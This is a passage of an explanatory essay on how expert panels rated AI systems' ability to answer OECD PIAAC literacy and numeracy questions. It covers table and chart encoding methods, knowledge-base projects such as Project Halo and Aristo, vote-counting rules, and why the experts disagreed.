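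Models can be trained to adapt other models. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), Gao, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 35 billion weights on records of stronger models doing this work, and its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%. They also used a shorter version of the benchmark, with a five-hour limit and 12 combinations of model and test. A score of 0 on this version means the adapted model is no better than the base model, and 100 means it is at least as good as the official one. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 62.9 with the help of training data that Gao and colleagues had downloaded in advance. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company uses the short version as one of its checks on whether new models could speed up AI research.

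### Compared with a year and a million dollars

Rank and colleagues put the cost of the processor at no more than about USD 30 for each pairing of a model and a benchmark. Running Opus 4.6, one of the more expensive agents, cost another USD 600 to 750 for all 28 pairings, or at most USD 27 each. One ten-hour attempt therefore cost less than USD 60. The OECD's budget would pay for more than 16,000 such attempts, and its one-year period is about 876 times as long as one attempt.

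Even the official versions look affordable by this standard. Rank and colleagues say such training takes thousands of processor hours. At their upper price of USD 3 an hour, 10,000 hours would cost USD 30,000. Salaries would add much more, but agents are starting to reduce those too. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to adapt its own training recipe to a smaller model, Luna. An employee quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* estimated that the job would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks.

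The million dollars was a ceiling, not an estimate of the cost, so we can't tell from these figures exactly how far the price has fallen. The jobs also differ. Each PostTrainBench attempt produces a system for one text-only benchmark, usually with plenty of similar material online. The OECD's team would have to build one system that covers all of numeracy, including pictures, and make much of its own practice material.

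Still, a group that wanted to know whether fine-tuning would enable a model to pass a test like PIAAC's literacy section could now try it for less than the Russell Sage Foundation's grant to the 2016 study. A failure would be harder to interpret than a success. TrainExplorer's models answered only 11% of the competition mathematics questions correctly, and the official versions of the same models, which had far more training, answered 29%. A larger budget would help with some of the remaining questions, but models this small might be unable to answer the rest after any amount of training.

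## How are vocabularies, tables and charts encoded for a machine?

Fine-tuning needs examples, and a team that has too few can write some of the knowledge into the system instead. Learned and hand-written knowledge are hard to separate in real systems, because people choose the form in which a program receives a table or a chart, and training then determines what the program does with it.

### Words and the relations between them

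The simplest encoding is a list of words that a program should treat as equivalent. If a leaflet uses the word "tool" and the question uses "instrument", a program that only compares spellings finds no match. Another kind of entry records that one thing is a type of another, so the program can apply a fact about animals to a question about dogs. WordNet, a large database of English words, contains both kinds of entry.

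*Question Answering via Integer Programming over Semi-Structured Knowledge* (Khashabi, Khot and colleagues, 2016) describes TableILP, a program that answers multiple-choice science questions for American fourth-graders, aged nine or ten, with the help of WordNet. TableILP scored 61.5% on 129 questions that the researchers had kept hidden, and 50.5% when they replaced WordNet with a simple check for shared words.

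Synonyms don't help when word order matters. One question asks how to change water from a liquid to a solid, and the options include raising and lowering the temperature. TableILP has a row for each change, and both rows contain "liquid" and "solid", so they match the question equally well. The researchers labelled one column as the starting state and another as the final state, and wrote patterns such as "X to a Y" to express this relation in English. The program finds "liquid to a solid" in the question and gives more weight to the row about lowering the temperature. Without the patterns it scored 55.6%. With 129 questions, that drop is not statistically significant, but the drop without WordNet is.

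Someone has to think of each pattern in advance, and English has many ways to say that water freezes.

### How a program keeps track of rows and columns

One of PIAAC's numeracy questions (item 20, at Level 2) shows a logbook in which a salesperson records the miles she travels for work. According to the OECD's *Experts' assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy*, test-takers must estimate her reimbursement for the last trip by multiplying the miles by a rate per mile and adding a fixed daily allowance. Here is a logbook with invented entries:

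| Date | Destination | Miles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May | Dayton | 140 |
| 9 May | Toledo | 220 |
| 14 May | Akron | 185 |

If the company pays $0.40 a mile and $30 a day, she is owed 185 × 0.40 + 30 = $104.

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, so the team has to flatten the table into one line. The middle of that line is "Dayton 140 9 May Toledo 220", with nothing to show that 140 is a distance and 9 is part of a date.

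Herzig, Nowak and colleagues (2020), in *TAPAS*, dealt with this by attaching extra labels to every token. They started from BERT. For the question "How many miles was the last trip?", some of the labels would be:

| Text | Question (0) or table (1) | Column | Row | Rank within column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "last" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "14 May" | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| "220" | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| "185" | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

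The rank gives the position of each number or date in a column, starting with 1 for the smallest. It helps with words like "most" and "last", because BERT splits numbers into pieces that carry little information about their size. TAPAS converts each label into a list of numbers and combines it with the numbers that represent the token. People chose to label rows, columns and ranks, but the model learns what to do with the labels during training.

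TAPAS then selects cells from a single column and picks an operation to perform on them (sum, count, average or none). For the last trip, it should select 185 and perform no operation, while for the total distance it should select all three distances and add them to get 545.

Nobody has to mark the right cells in the training data when the answer is a calculated number. Suppose the question is how far she drove on the first two trips, and the model only knows that the answer is 360. It currently gives the three distances probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 of belonging to the answer. It calculates a provisional result for each operation by weighting the cells with these probabilities:

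- Sum: 0.9 × 140 + 0.8 × 220 + 0.1 × 185 = 320.5
- Count: 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.8
- Average: 320.5 / 1.8 = 178.1

If it gives the operations probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, its overall prediction is 0.7 × 320.5 + 0.1 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 178.1, or about 260. Training adjusts the weights to bring the prediction closer to 360, partly by making "sum" more probable.

A model trained this way could reach the right number from the wrong cells. Herzig and colleagues checked a sample of the model's correct calculations on WikiTQ, a set of complex questions about Wikipedia tables, and found that it had selected the right cells in 96% of them.

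Before this training, the model learned to fill in hidden words in 6.2 million Wikipedia tables and the text around them. It then scored 67.2% on SQA, a set of linked questions about tables, where the best earlier system had scored 55.1%. On WikiTQ, after extra training on another set of table questions, it scored 48.7%, compared with 44.5% for the best earlier system. In a test with shorter training, removing the row and column labels cut the WikiTQ score from 29.0% to 17.3%. Removing the ranks raised the WikiTQ score slightly but lowered the SQA score.

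TAPAS could not have finished the logbook question. It can perform only one operation on a set of cells, so it can find the 185 miles but can't multiply them by a rate and add an allowance. It also has a limit of 512 tokens, and tables that were too long accounted for a tenth of its errors on WikiTQ.

### How a chart becomes a table

A bar chart usually starts as a table, and one way to make the chart readable for a language model is to recover that table from the image. In *DePlot*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) trained a model to do this for line, dot, bar and pie charts. DePlot receives the image and writes out the table as text, with vertical bars between cells and a new line for each row. The researchers gave this text to a large language model, along with a question about the chart and one solved example. The language model reasons in words or writes a short Python program,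 which a computer then runs.

Earlier systems combined several components, including text recognition and rules that people wrote for each type of chart. One of these, ChartOCR, scored 81.0 on an older measure that checks only whether the system recovered the right numbers. Liu and colleagues introduced a stricter measure that compares each number along with its row and column headings, on which ChartOCR scored 60.1. It could read many of the values but often put them under the wrong labels. DePlot scored 94.2 on the stricter measure.

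The best combination answered 67.6% of the human-written questions in ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts. The previous record was 38.2%, held by a model fine-tuned on tens of thousands of examples. The researchers generated ten answers in words and ten with programs, then took the most common answer. Much of the gain came from the language model. Given the same DePlot tables and one attempt at reasoning in words, GPT-3 scored 36.5% and Google's FlanPaLM scored 57.8%.

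The conversion loses anything that doesn't fit in a table. One question compares an average with the highest grey bar, but DePlot's table doesn't record colours, so the language model had to guess which bars were grey. In one attempt it picked the wrong bars and still got the right answer. DePlot scored 66.6% on PlotQA, against 91.5% for the fine-tuned model and 80.5% for humans. This is partly because PlotQA's computer-generated questions are often about colours and shapes, which the table leaves out, and partly because they follow a small number of templates, which a model can learn from thousands of examples but not from one.

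DePlot was also less accurate on unfamiliar charts. It scored 78 for recovering the table on ten charts from a website outside its training data. Nearby text caused errors, and the model had difficulty with labels joined to their bars by arrows.

A system that extracts a graph's values itself would not break the OECD's 2022 rule against typing them in. But DePlot came out in December 2022, three months after the second round of ratings. An expert considering PIAAC's question with two bar charts in 2021 or 2022 could have assumed a system like ChartOCR, and would have had to guess how much a year's work could improve it.

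### Who supplies each part of the logbook answer?

A team in 2021 could have combined these methods to answer the logbook question roughly as follows:

| Step | Result | Where the knowledge comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the picture of the logbook into a table | Three rows, three columns | Learned from images with known contents |
| Label the rows, columns and ranks | 185 is in row 3, column 3 | A labelling procedure that people wrote |
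| Find the miles for the last trip | 185 | Learned from questions about tables |
| Find the rate and allowance in the text | $0.40 and $30 | Learned from reading questions |
| Choose the calculation | Miles × rate + allowance | A formula that people wrote |
| Calculate | $104 | Ordinary arithmetic in a program |

The team could save effort by also writing a rule for the third step, such as "take the bottom row". But that rule would fail if a logbook listed the newest trip first, because the program would read the entry for Dayton and output $86. The formula would also fail if the trip to Akron lasted two days. The correct amount would be $134, but a formula that adds the allowance only once would still produce $104.

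When a language model writes the calculation, as Liu and colleagues had one do for charts, people supply only a solved example instead of a formula. The model then has to work out from the wording whether to count one day or two.

When the experts discussed this question at their 2021 meeting, according to the OECD, one group argued that a team could fine-tune a general question-answering system on enough similar tables. The other group accepted that this might work for the logbook, but doubted that a team could also solve all the other numeracy problems and combine the solutions in a single system. The steps above give some support to that doubt, since four of the six would be useless for counting bottles in a photograph.

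### Project Halo: a chemistry textbook in formal rules

Project Halo nearly carried out the OECD's thought experiment more than a decade before the 2016 study. Vulcan, the investment company of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, wanted to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer science questions. According to *Project Halo Update*, Vulcan first asked AI experts to encode 70 pages of the syllabus for Advanced Placement (AP) chemistry, a college-level course that American students take in high school.

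Vulcan gave three teams, from SRI International, Cycorp and Ontoprise, four months so that they could make good use of their existing technology but couldn't significantly revise it. It chose chemistry partly because the selected pages did not require a program to understand diagrams.

The teams wrote the textbook's contents as concepts, relations and rules. For example, a strong base is a strong electrolyte, and a strong electrolyte separates completely into ions in water. Given that sodium hydroxide is a strong base, the program can then work out the concentration of ions in a sodium hydroxide solution. SRI hired four chemists, who condensed the 70 pages into a 35-page summary. Its engineers then turned the summary into about 150 laws and 65 terms. Ontoprise began with the textbook alone and found that its system covered about 30% of the sample questions. It then revised the rules using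 those questions, which raised coverage to about 70%.

Vulcan then locked the systems away and released 100 new exam questions. The systems could not read English, so each team spent two weeks translating the questions into its own formal language, and a committee checked that the translations didn't add or leave out information. Three chemistry professors marked the answers and explanations.

Most of the professors gave the systems more than 40% for correct answers. Vulcan considered this comparable to a 3 on the AP exam's five-point scale, slightly above the students' average of 2.82. On the multiple-choice questions, SRI and Ontoprise got about 70% and Cycorp slightly more than 50%. The systems got lower marks for their explanations, and some of Cycorp's explanations were more than 16 pages long.

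Vulcan deliberately set a test it expected to expose the technology's weaknesses, and the systems did better than expected. But they had a lot of human help. People interpreted the English questions for them, which is a large part of taking an exam.

All three systems failed on some questions that a student might find easy, such as how the small 3 in HNO₃ differs from a 3 written in front of it. They contained the relevant facts but had no method for comparing two things. Engineers who didn't know chemistry well had also encoded some of it incorrectly. SRI, which used chemists from the start, had the best overall results. The project's next system, AURA, let experts in physics, chemistry and biology write the knowledge base themselves.

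The encoding cost each team about USD 10,000 per page. At that price, the OECD's million dollars would pay for 100 pages. That might cover a short course, but PIAAC has no textbook, and its newspaper articles and web pages could be about almost anything an adult knows.

### Aristo: from tables of facts to language models

The Allen Institute for AI, which Paul Allen also founded, took up the same aim in 2014 with Aristo, a system for answering school science exams. Aristo read the questions in their original English but attempted only multiple-choice questions without diagrams.

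Part of its knowledge came from 65 tables that people had made for the purpose. Jauhar, Turney and Hovy (2016), in *Tables as Semi-structured Knowledge for Question Answering*, counted 3,851 facts in the tables, one per row. A row about melting reads as a sentence about a solid changing into a liquid when heated. A program can use the column headings, such as "Initial State", to identify what type of thing each cell contains.

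TableILP, the program that used WordNet, draws on about 5,000 rows in these tables and 2,600 more that software extracted from science texts. For each question, it selects up to seven tables and 20 rows from each, then looks for the strongest chain of matches between the question and one of the answers. To find the month with the most daylight in New York State, it links New York to the northern hemisphere, the longest day to the summer solstice, and the solstice in that hemisphere to June.

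The structure of the tables helped. A search program given the same rows as plain sentences scored 51.2%, ten points less than TableILP. But a program that counted how often words appear together in 280 gigabytes of web text scored 60.7%, about the same as TableILP, without anyone making tables for it. The two got different questions right, and combining these methods with a text search raised the score to 69.0%. Aristo's full system scored 71.3% that year, according to *Combining Retrieval, Statistics, and Inference to Answer Elementary Science Questions* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2016).

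The people who made the tables worked from study guides and a set of development questions. TableILP scored 85.0% on the development questions, 23.5 points more than on the hidden ones. The text search and the word-counting program also did better on the development questions, by 12 to 13 points, so those questions were probably easier. The remaining 11 or so points may come from fitting the tables to questions their makers had already seen. An expert who can see all the PIAAC questions while imagining how to encode knowledge for them could easily make the same mistake.

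Language models soon made the tables unnecessary. In 2016, the best system scored 59.3% on the eighth-grade exam, for students of about 13 or 14. Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) reported 91.6% for Aristo in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*. Most of the improvement came from BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, which the researchers had fine-tuned on reading and science questions. By then they had dropped the program that reasoned over tables.

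Aristo still searched a collection of texts for relevant sentences and gave them to the language models. In 17 of 30 errors that the researchers inspected, none of the sentences supported the correct answer. In another error, Aristo found that the Moon takes 27.3 days to circle the Earth but didn't choose "30 days" as the approximate time. It scored 6% on a simple counting test with four options, well below chance, because it kept choosing "three".

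The 91.6% also excludes questions with diagrams, which make up about 70% of the eighth-grade exam and which Aristo did not attempt. PIAAC's numeracy test also relies on images, so in 2019 Aristo's success would have been poor evidence that a system could pass that test.

### Models that read the page directly

A team preparing for PIAAC today would probably start with a model that accepts images as well as text. Such a model can answer the question from a picture of the logbook, without a separate table reader or a formula from the team, though it can still misread the page.

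*DenTab* (2026) tested models on images of tables from dentists' cost estimates. The best model answered 73.2% of the questions correctly. The researchers then replaced each image with a correct copy of the table in HTML, the code behind web pages, which marks every row and cell. Scores rose sharply in most categories, and one model reached 99.2% on questions that required looking up a value by its heading. Many of the errors therefore came from reading the images. *WildTableBench* (2026), which used dense tables from real life, found a similar pattern. For nearly all the models, more than half of the errors came from finding the wrong cell or misreading the right one.

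*MERIT* (2026) found a different balance of errors. A small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, made 405 errors, including 167 in seeing the table and 199 in reasoning about what it saw. Further training reduced the total to 290, fewer than the 328 made by a model four times as large. *MERIT* and *WildTableBench* used different tables, which probably explains much of their disagreement.

Half of the 167 errors involved colour. The researchers had added 486 questions about tables with randomly coloured cells, so colour came up far more often than in ordinary documents. But every model they tested had trouble with colour. These models receive the colours and still get them wrong, whereas DePlot failed on grey bars because its tables contained no colours.

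Stronger models have made mistakes with table structure too. *TABVERSE* (2026) found wrong totals in answers from several models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, because a model had skipped a row or counted it twice. Models also often gave a position that was off by one because they had counted the heading as the first row. This error is partly a matter of convention, and a clearer instruction might fix it. *Beyond Linearization* (2026) describes a leading model that counted 22 songs released only as singles in a table that listed 18. In another table, which repeated the same columns side by side, the model couldn't find the next name in the list. These individual failures don't show how often such errors happen, and newer models may make fewer of them.

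Chart researchers have moved on to harder images. *Beyond Single Plots* (2026) introduces a set of questions about pictures that contain several charts, and some of the questions don't say which chart to look at. PIAAC's bar-chart question is a milder case, because each of its two charts has a clear title.

In the invented logbook, a model that reads the row above the correct one would use 220 miles instead of 185 and answer $118, even if its arithmetic were correct. Some researchers still add an encoding step to prevent this kind of mistake. The system in *Beyond Linearization* breaks a table into short three-part statements and ranks them by relevance before the language model answers. These statements resemble the entries in Aristo's store of facts, except that a program now writes them.

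## What ratings did the assumption produce, and why did experts disagree?

The 11 experts who rated PIAAC in December 2021 could imagine a team fine-tuning BERT and adding a table reader like TAPAS. By majority vote, they judged that AI could answer 80% of the literacy questions. The 2016 panel had none of these methods, and its votes, counted the same way, come to 55%. In numeracy, the ratings fell from about 80% in 2016 to 66% in 2021–22. Computers had surely not become worse at numeracy, and the OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education* calls the decline implausible.

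### Three ways to count the same votes

The percentages depend on the counting method. For the follow-up, the OECD mainly used the majority vote, leaving out ties. In the 2016 study, Elliott averaged the experts' ratings of each question, then averaged the results across questions. To compare the two years, the OECD recounted the 2016 votes by majority, so its 2016 figures differ from Elliott's published figures. Elliott's second count, which needed only three yes votes, gave higher percentages than either method.

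Here is how the three rules treat an invented test of three questions, with 11 experts voting:

| Votes (yes–no) | Average | Majority | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–2 | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |
| 6–5 | 0.55 | 1 | 1 |
| 4–7 | 0.36 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | 58% | 67% | 100% |

On the real literacy test in 2016, the experts' average rating put computers at about the same level as adults at Level 2. When yes votes from at least three experts were enough, computers came close to Level 3, as Elliott reports in Issues in Science and Technology. Elliott meant the second result as an upper bound that would allow for little-known techniques. But three experts might also say yes because they read the instructions more generously than the others, and the votes alone don't show which explanation is right.

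The majority rule is easy to misread. If six of 11 experts say yes to every question and the other five say no to every question, AI gets 100%, although nearly half of the panel thinks it would fail every question. The average rule would give 55%, which describes the panel's views no better, because none of the experts expects AI to get about half the questions right.

### Literacy went up

By majority vote, the literacy results were:

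| Difficulty | Number of questions | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and below | 7 | 100% | 100% |
| Level 2 | 15 | 71% | 93% |
| Level 3 | 23 | 48% | 68% |
| Level 4 and above | 12 | 20% | 70% |
| All questions | 57 | 55% | 80% |

In 2021, three of the 57 questions ended in ties. The percentages for that year work out to 43 questions that AI could answer and 11 that it could not. Counting the ties as failures would lower the total from 80% to 75%. Giving less weight to hesitant answers instead raises the total from 80% to 81%, and also treating "Maybe" as half a yes raises it to 83%.

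The experts agreed fairly well. On average, 78% of those who answered yes or no sided with the majority. A fifth of all answers were "Maybe" or "Don't know", so the vote on a typical question was about seven to two. The OECD also tried a stricter rule that required a two-thirds majority, which 48 questions met. The results hardly changed except at Level 4 and above, where AI's score rose from 70% to 86%, but only seven questions remained at that level.

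An adult in the middle of Level 3 would be expected to answer 67% of the literacy test correctly, and one in the middle of Level 4 would be expected to answer 86%. The 2021 rating falls between the two. Only 10% of adults in the participating OECD countries score above Level 3. The OECD therefore estimated that AI could affect the literacy tasks of 59% of the workforce, the share who use literacy daily at work and score at Level 3 or below.

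Among the six experts who served both times, AI's score rose from 48% to 85%, more than it did for the full panels. The rise therefore does not seem to come from replacing pessimists with optimists. Of the five new experts on the 11-member panel in 2021, two gave the lowest literacy ratings and two gave the highest.

The OECD describes the increase in experts' average ratings as significant, but the statistical evidence is weaker than that suggests. The p-value is 0.08 for the full panels, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and 0.05 for the six experts who served twice. Both figures come from one-sided tests, which consider only the possibility of an increase, and two-sided tests would roughly double them. With so few experts, though, even a large change could easily miss the threshold. Five of the six raised their ratings, and pre-trained language models had transformed the field between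 the two panels, so the rise is easy to believe even if its size is uncertain.

### Numeracy appeared to go down

The numeracy figures for 2021–22 cover all 15 experts:

| Difficulty | Number of questions | AI could answer, by majority | Questions with a two-thirds majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and below | 9 | 67% | 2 |
| Level 2 | 21 | 75% | 11 |
| Level 3 | 20 | 63% | 4 |
| Level 4 and above | 6 | 40% | 1 |
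| All questions | 56 | 66% | 18 |

The experts expected AI to do slightly worse on the easiest questions than on those at Level 2. For instance, they gave AI their lowest rating on the bottle question because the packaging hides many of the bottles. People do better on the easiest questions than on Level 2 questions, and an adult in the middle of Level 2 answers 89% of the easiest ones correctly.

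The average majority was only 62%, or roughly eight votes to five without the uncertain answers, and one vote often decided whether a question counted as a success. At Level 4 and above, AI's score fell by 35 percentage points, from 75% in 2016 to 40%. There are only six questions at those levels, and the OECD leaves out ties, so the score must have gone from three out of four to two out of five, with one fewer question rated yes and two more rated no.

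The fall also disappears when we look only at the experts who served on both panels. The next table gives the percentage of numeracy questions that each of them thought AI could answer, leaving out "Maybe":

| Expert | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Jerry Hobbs | 98 | 95 |
| Jim Spohrer | 91 | 98 |
| Vasile Rus | 70 | 2 |
| Kenneth Forbus | 51 | 98 |
| Arthur Graesser | 21 | 59 |
| Ernest Davis | 19 | 48 |
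| Average | 58 | 67 |

Four of the six gave clearly or slightly higher ratings than before, and Hobbs's ratings hardly changed. Without Rus, the average rises from 56 to 80. By majority vote among all six, AI's score on Level 3 questions rises from 54% to 93%, whereas with the full panels it falls by 19 points.

Rus, who works on language processing at the University of Memphis, moved from 70% to 2% largely because he was rating a different kind of system, not because he thought the technology had got worse. He told the other experts that he had assumed a more general system in 2021 than in 2016. In literacy, where he was also the only one of the six to lower his ratings, he had in mind a system that could handle reading tasks as flexibly as a person.

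Another possible reason for the decline, according to the OECD, is that the 2016 panel knew of little research on problems like PIAAC's and overestimated what computers could do. That panel was less certain, giving at least three uncertain answers on about half of the numeracy questions, compared with 18% in 2021–22. Its members also agreed more, with an average majority of 74%. As research expanded, experts may have become more confident and had more to disagree about. This might explain part of the change, but not why several people thought AI would fail on nearly every question.

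The number of experts with such extreme views depends on which panel we count. The OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills* describes four pessimists and four optimists among the original 11 experts. Among all 15, five had an average rating of 20% or lower and four had an average of 80% or higher. The fifth pessimist was one of the specialists who joined in 2022. Elsewhere, the OECD counts five optimists among the 15, presumably because it used a slightly different cutoff.

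This split changes the OECD's employment estimates. AI could affect the numeracy tasks of 27% of workers if its numeracy is comparable to that of adults at Level 2, and 44% if it is comparable to that of adults at Level 3.

### The argument about two bar charts

Most of the disagreement was over numeracy, but the clearest example is item 15, a Level 2 literacy question. Test-takers see a short newspaper article on a financial topic with two bar charts, each ranking ten countries on a different financial indicator. They must name two countries whose values on one of the indicators fall within a certain range. A person can ignore the article, pick the right chart from its title, find the bars of the right length and read off the countries.

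According to the OECD, the experts split evenly on several questions with graphs, so they discussed this one in more depth at their online meeting. They generally agreed that reading charts was still hard for AI. The optimists argued that a team with enough similar charts could nevertheless train a system to answer the question within the year and the million dollars allowed.

The pessimists replied that nobody had yet built a general system that could answer arithmetic problems in ordinary language and also handle graphs, images and the test's other formats. They argued that building one would take technological breakthroughs, which the budget could not buy.

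Both sides could be right, because the optimists were talking about a system for questions like item 15 and the pessimists about a system for everything in the test. They could agree that no general system existed and that a program trained on thousands of bar charts could answer item 15. The optimists could still answer "yes" for that item, while the pessimists answered "no" because the program would be useless for the next question.

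The experts had a similar argument about questions that contained only text. Some thought that matching words, as in the telephone question, would be enough to answer certain questions. Others thought that a system for the whole test, and for similar questions outside it, would have to interpret the language, so they gave lower ratings even on questions where matching words might have worked.

### One system for each question, or one for all of them

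The experts were rating two different claims, which use nearly the same words in a different order:

On the narrow reading, someone could build a system to answer any given question, but each question might need a different system. On the general reading, someone could build a single system that answers every question.

If the general claim is true, the narrow one must be too, because the same system works for every question. But the narrow claim could be true even if the general one is false, since different questions may need different systems.

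Suppose a test has one question about a text, one about a table and one about a chart, and that a team could build either of two systems with current techniques:

| | Text question | Table question | Chart question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, a language model with a table reader | Correct | Correct | Wrong | 2 out of 3 |
| System B, a chart reader | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | 1 out of 3 |

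Three experts can agree about exactly what each system can do and still give AI different scores. An expert who accepts a different system for each question answers yes to all three questions, and AI scores 100%. An expert who wants a single system picks the better one, System A, and AI scores 67%. An expert who thinks a system must handle the whole test to get credit for any part answers no to all three, and AI scores zero.

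We can write the first two scores as formulas. Let *a*(*s*, *q*) be 1 if system *s* answers question *q* correctly and 0 if it does not, and let *n* be the number of questions:

> Narrow score = (1/*n*) Σ_q max_s *a*(*s*, *q*)
>
> General score = max_s (1/*n*) Σ_q *a*(*s*, *q*)

The narrow score is based on the best system for each question, while the general score is based on one system for all of them. The general score can therefore never be higher than the narrow score. The two are equal only if one system answers every question that any of the systems can answer.

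The numeracy ratings look much like this example. Some experts said no to nearly every question and others said yes to nearly every one, and the majorities were about equally thin at every level of difficulty. If the experts had mainly disagreed about particular techniques, such as how well a program could read maps, they would have split over the questions with maps and agreed about many of the others. Numeracy questions also mix more formats than literacy questions, which are mostly text. The more formats a test has, the further apart the narrow and general scores are likely to be.

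The OECD had told the experts to assume one system for each domain, so the optimists who rated questions separately were not following the instructions. But the pessimists may have required more than the instructions did. Some of them wanted a system that could also answer similar questions outside PIAAC, which makes "every question" cover far more than the 56 in the numeracy test. Assuming one system also doesn't mean that it has to answer every question to get credit for any, so System A should get two yeses.

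The experts agreed on more than their ratings suggest. The OECD found general agreement that AI could solve most of the literacy questions as isolated problems, given enough training on similar ones, but could not yet handle the whole literacy test as well as a high-performing person. The experts also thought that systems built for isolated questions would be limited to PIAAC and have no practical implications. This counts against the argument that a system passing the test would show what firms could soon automate.

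### Three designs for a single system

When the experts discussed numeracy in December 2021, they focused mostly on three designs. The bar-chart question is a convenient way to compare them, even though it comes from the literacy test.

One of the optimists proposed a *classifier* that would recognise item 15 as a bar-chart question and pass it to a chart reader, which the team would have trained on a huge number of similar charts. A logbook would go to a different program. The experts thought that current techniques were good enough for this, provided the team had the data. But the system would be *brittle*, meaning that small changes to a question could make it fail. A question that combined a bar chart with a map might not fit any of the classifier's question types, and even a correct classification would not help if the chart looked very different from those in the training data.

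An expert with ratings near the middle preferred to build separate components for general abilities, including language understanding, image processing, analogical reasoning and problem solving. For item 15, the language component would identify the indicator and range in the question, the image component would find the bars, and the problem-solving component would compare the values. The language component would also read the logbook question, so a team could reuse much more of its work than with the classifier. But the components would have to work together, and a mistake in one would affect the rest. For example, if the image component misread a bar, the comparison would give the wrong country.

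Some of the experts who gave low ratings suggested a *multimodal* model, which takes in several kinds of material, such as text and images, and learns many types of task together. It would receive the charts and the question at the same time, without anyone dividing the work into steps. Its supporters hoped that this joint learning would make the model more general and better at reasoning. The experts rated AI low because this approach was still under development in 2021.

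Telling experts to imagine "one system" did not settle their disagreement, because a classifier can join separate systems into one. In the three-question example, a program that sends text and tables to System A and charts to System B would score 100%, so the general score would equal the narrow one. Since this program counts as one system, anyone who objects to it must have another reason, probably that it would fail on new questions. That concern is reasonable, but nobody can check it by looking only at the questions in the test.

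### Would USD 10 million have helped?

The more optimistic experts told the OECD that a team with a budget of more than USD 10 million could develop systems that mastered the literacy test. The pessimists answered that a general system for literacy needed major advances in language technology, so money was not the obstacle.

The optimists' position implies that USD 1 million would not be enough to master the whole test. Yet under that limit, several of them had said yes to almost every literacy question, and the most optimistic had said yes to all of them. They may have been allowing the team a separate budget for each question or group of similar questions. An expert who rates questions one at a time never has to add up the costs. If Systems A and B in the example cost USD 700,000 each, either is affordable, but a classifier that uses both would cost at least USD 1.4 million.

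A larger budget would pay for both systems and the classifier, which supports the optimists, but it would not necessarily make the result less brittle. Although the team could buy more examples and cover more types of chart, the pessimists doubted that adding more narrow abilities would ever produce a general one. The dispute over money was therefore partly a dispute over generality. The optimists had a good case that money would help if the system only had to pass PIAAC, but the pessimists' doubts were reasonable in 2021 if it had to answer anything an adult might face in daily life.

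The 11 experts thought that the numeracy questions were no harder for AI in principle than the literacy questions, but that current systems would do worse on them because few people had invested in solving such problems. Researchers had concentrated on tasks with clearer practical uses. With few real projects to judge from, it is especially hard to estimate what a hypothetical year of serious work would achieve.

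### When does "current" end?

The four specialists who rated numeracy in September 2022 disagreed about time. They did not see the variety of questions as an obstacle to rating a single system.

Research on mathematical reasoning had sped up over the previous year, and large laboratories were working on models that could process both images and text. The three specialists who gave middle to high ratings argued that AI was already close to solving the numeracy test, so a development project would probably succeed in less than a year. The specialist who gave the lowest ratings pointed out that existing techniques could not solve the test yet, but he agreed that AI would probably be able to within a year.

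All four therefore expected much the same thing to happen. They differed over whether to count it as a *current* capability. Invented scores for September 2022 show how far apart their ratings could be:

| What the expert counts | Score |
|---|---|
| Existing techniques as they stand | 40% |
| Existing techniques after a year of adaptation | 60% |
| A year of adaptation, plus any new techniques that appear during it | 90% |

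The OECD's wording best fits the middle row. The most pessimistic specialist seems to have been closer to the top row. At least some of the others seem to have been closer to the bottom row, because they expected the surge in research to improve AI's numeracy during the preparation period. If so, neither side was rating quite what the OECD had asked about.

In a slow-moving field the bottom two rows would be almost the same, and nobody would need to choose between them.

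### Did the 2022 instructions settle the disagreement?

If the revised instructions worked, the experts' ratings should have moved closer together. The OECD measured this with the standard deviation of the experts' average ratings, which is larger when experts disagree more. In numeracy it was 22.3 in 2016, 35.1 in December 2021 and 24.0 in September 2022. The new instructions seem to have brought the spread back to roughly its 2016 level, but it was still well above the 14.5 to 17.3 the OECD found in literacy and science.

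Even this partial improvement is uncertain. The 2022 figure comes from only four people, so replacing one of them could change it a lot. They were also specialists in the subject, unlike most of the original panel, and they were rating the technology nine months later. Any of these differences could have reduced the spread even if the instructions had no effect. Having the original 11 experts rate numeracy again under the new rules would have been a better test.

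In the OECD's study of PISA science questions, which also used the revised approach, the experts agreed about as closely as the literacy experts had under the old instructions. Because the science questions were mostly text, this is weak evidence that the revision improved agreement. The variety of formats in the numeracy test probably contributed more to the disagreement there than the wording of the instructions did.

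The discussions give more reason to think that the changes helped with generality. The specialists described a system in advance and saw nine varied examples, which gave them a shared idea of what they were rating, and they did not repeat the argument over item 15. The larger budget also removed the complaint about USD 1 million.

To deal with the remaining dispute, the OECD concluded that future instructions should allow less time. A shorter period would make new techniques less likely to appear, but it would also give the imagined team less time to adapt the old ones. An expert might then say no only because three months was too short to collect the charts. The OECD could instead have kept the full year and told the experts that the team may use only methods published by the day of the rating.

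## Did the ratings match what real systems could do?

Nobody built the system the experts were imagining, which would have been the best way to settle their disagreements, but the OECD ran a smaller check with a different test. In 2022, experts rated science questions from PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds. Researchers later gave most of the same questions to GPT-3.5, the language model behind the first version of ChatGPT.

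### How 45 experts rated the science questions

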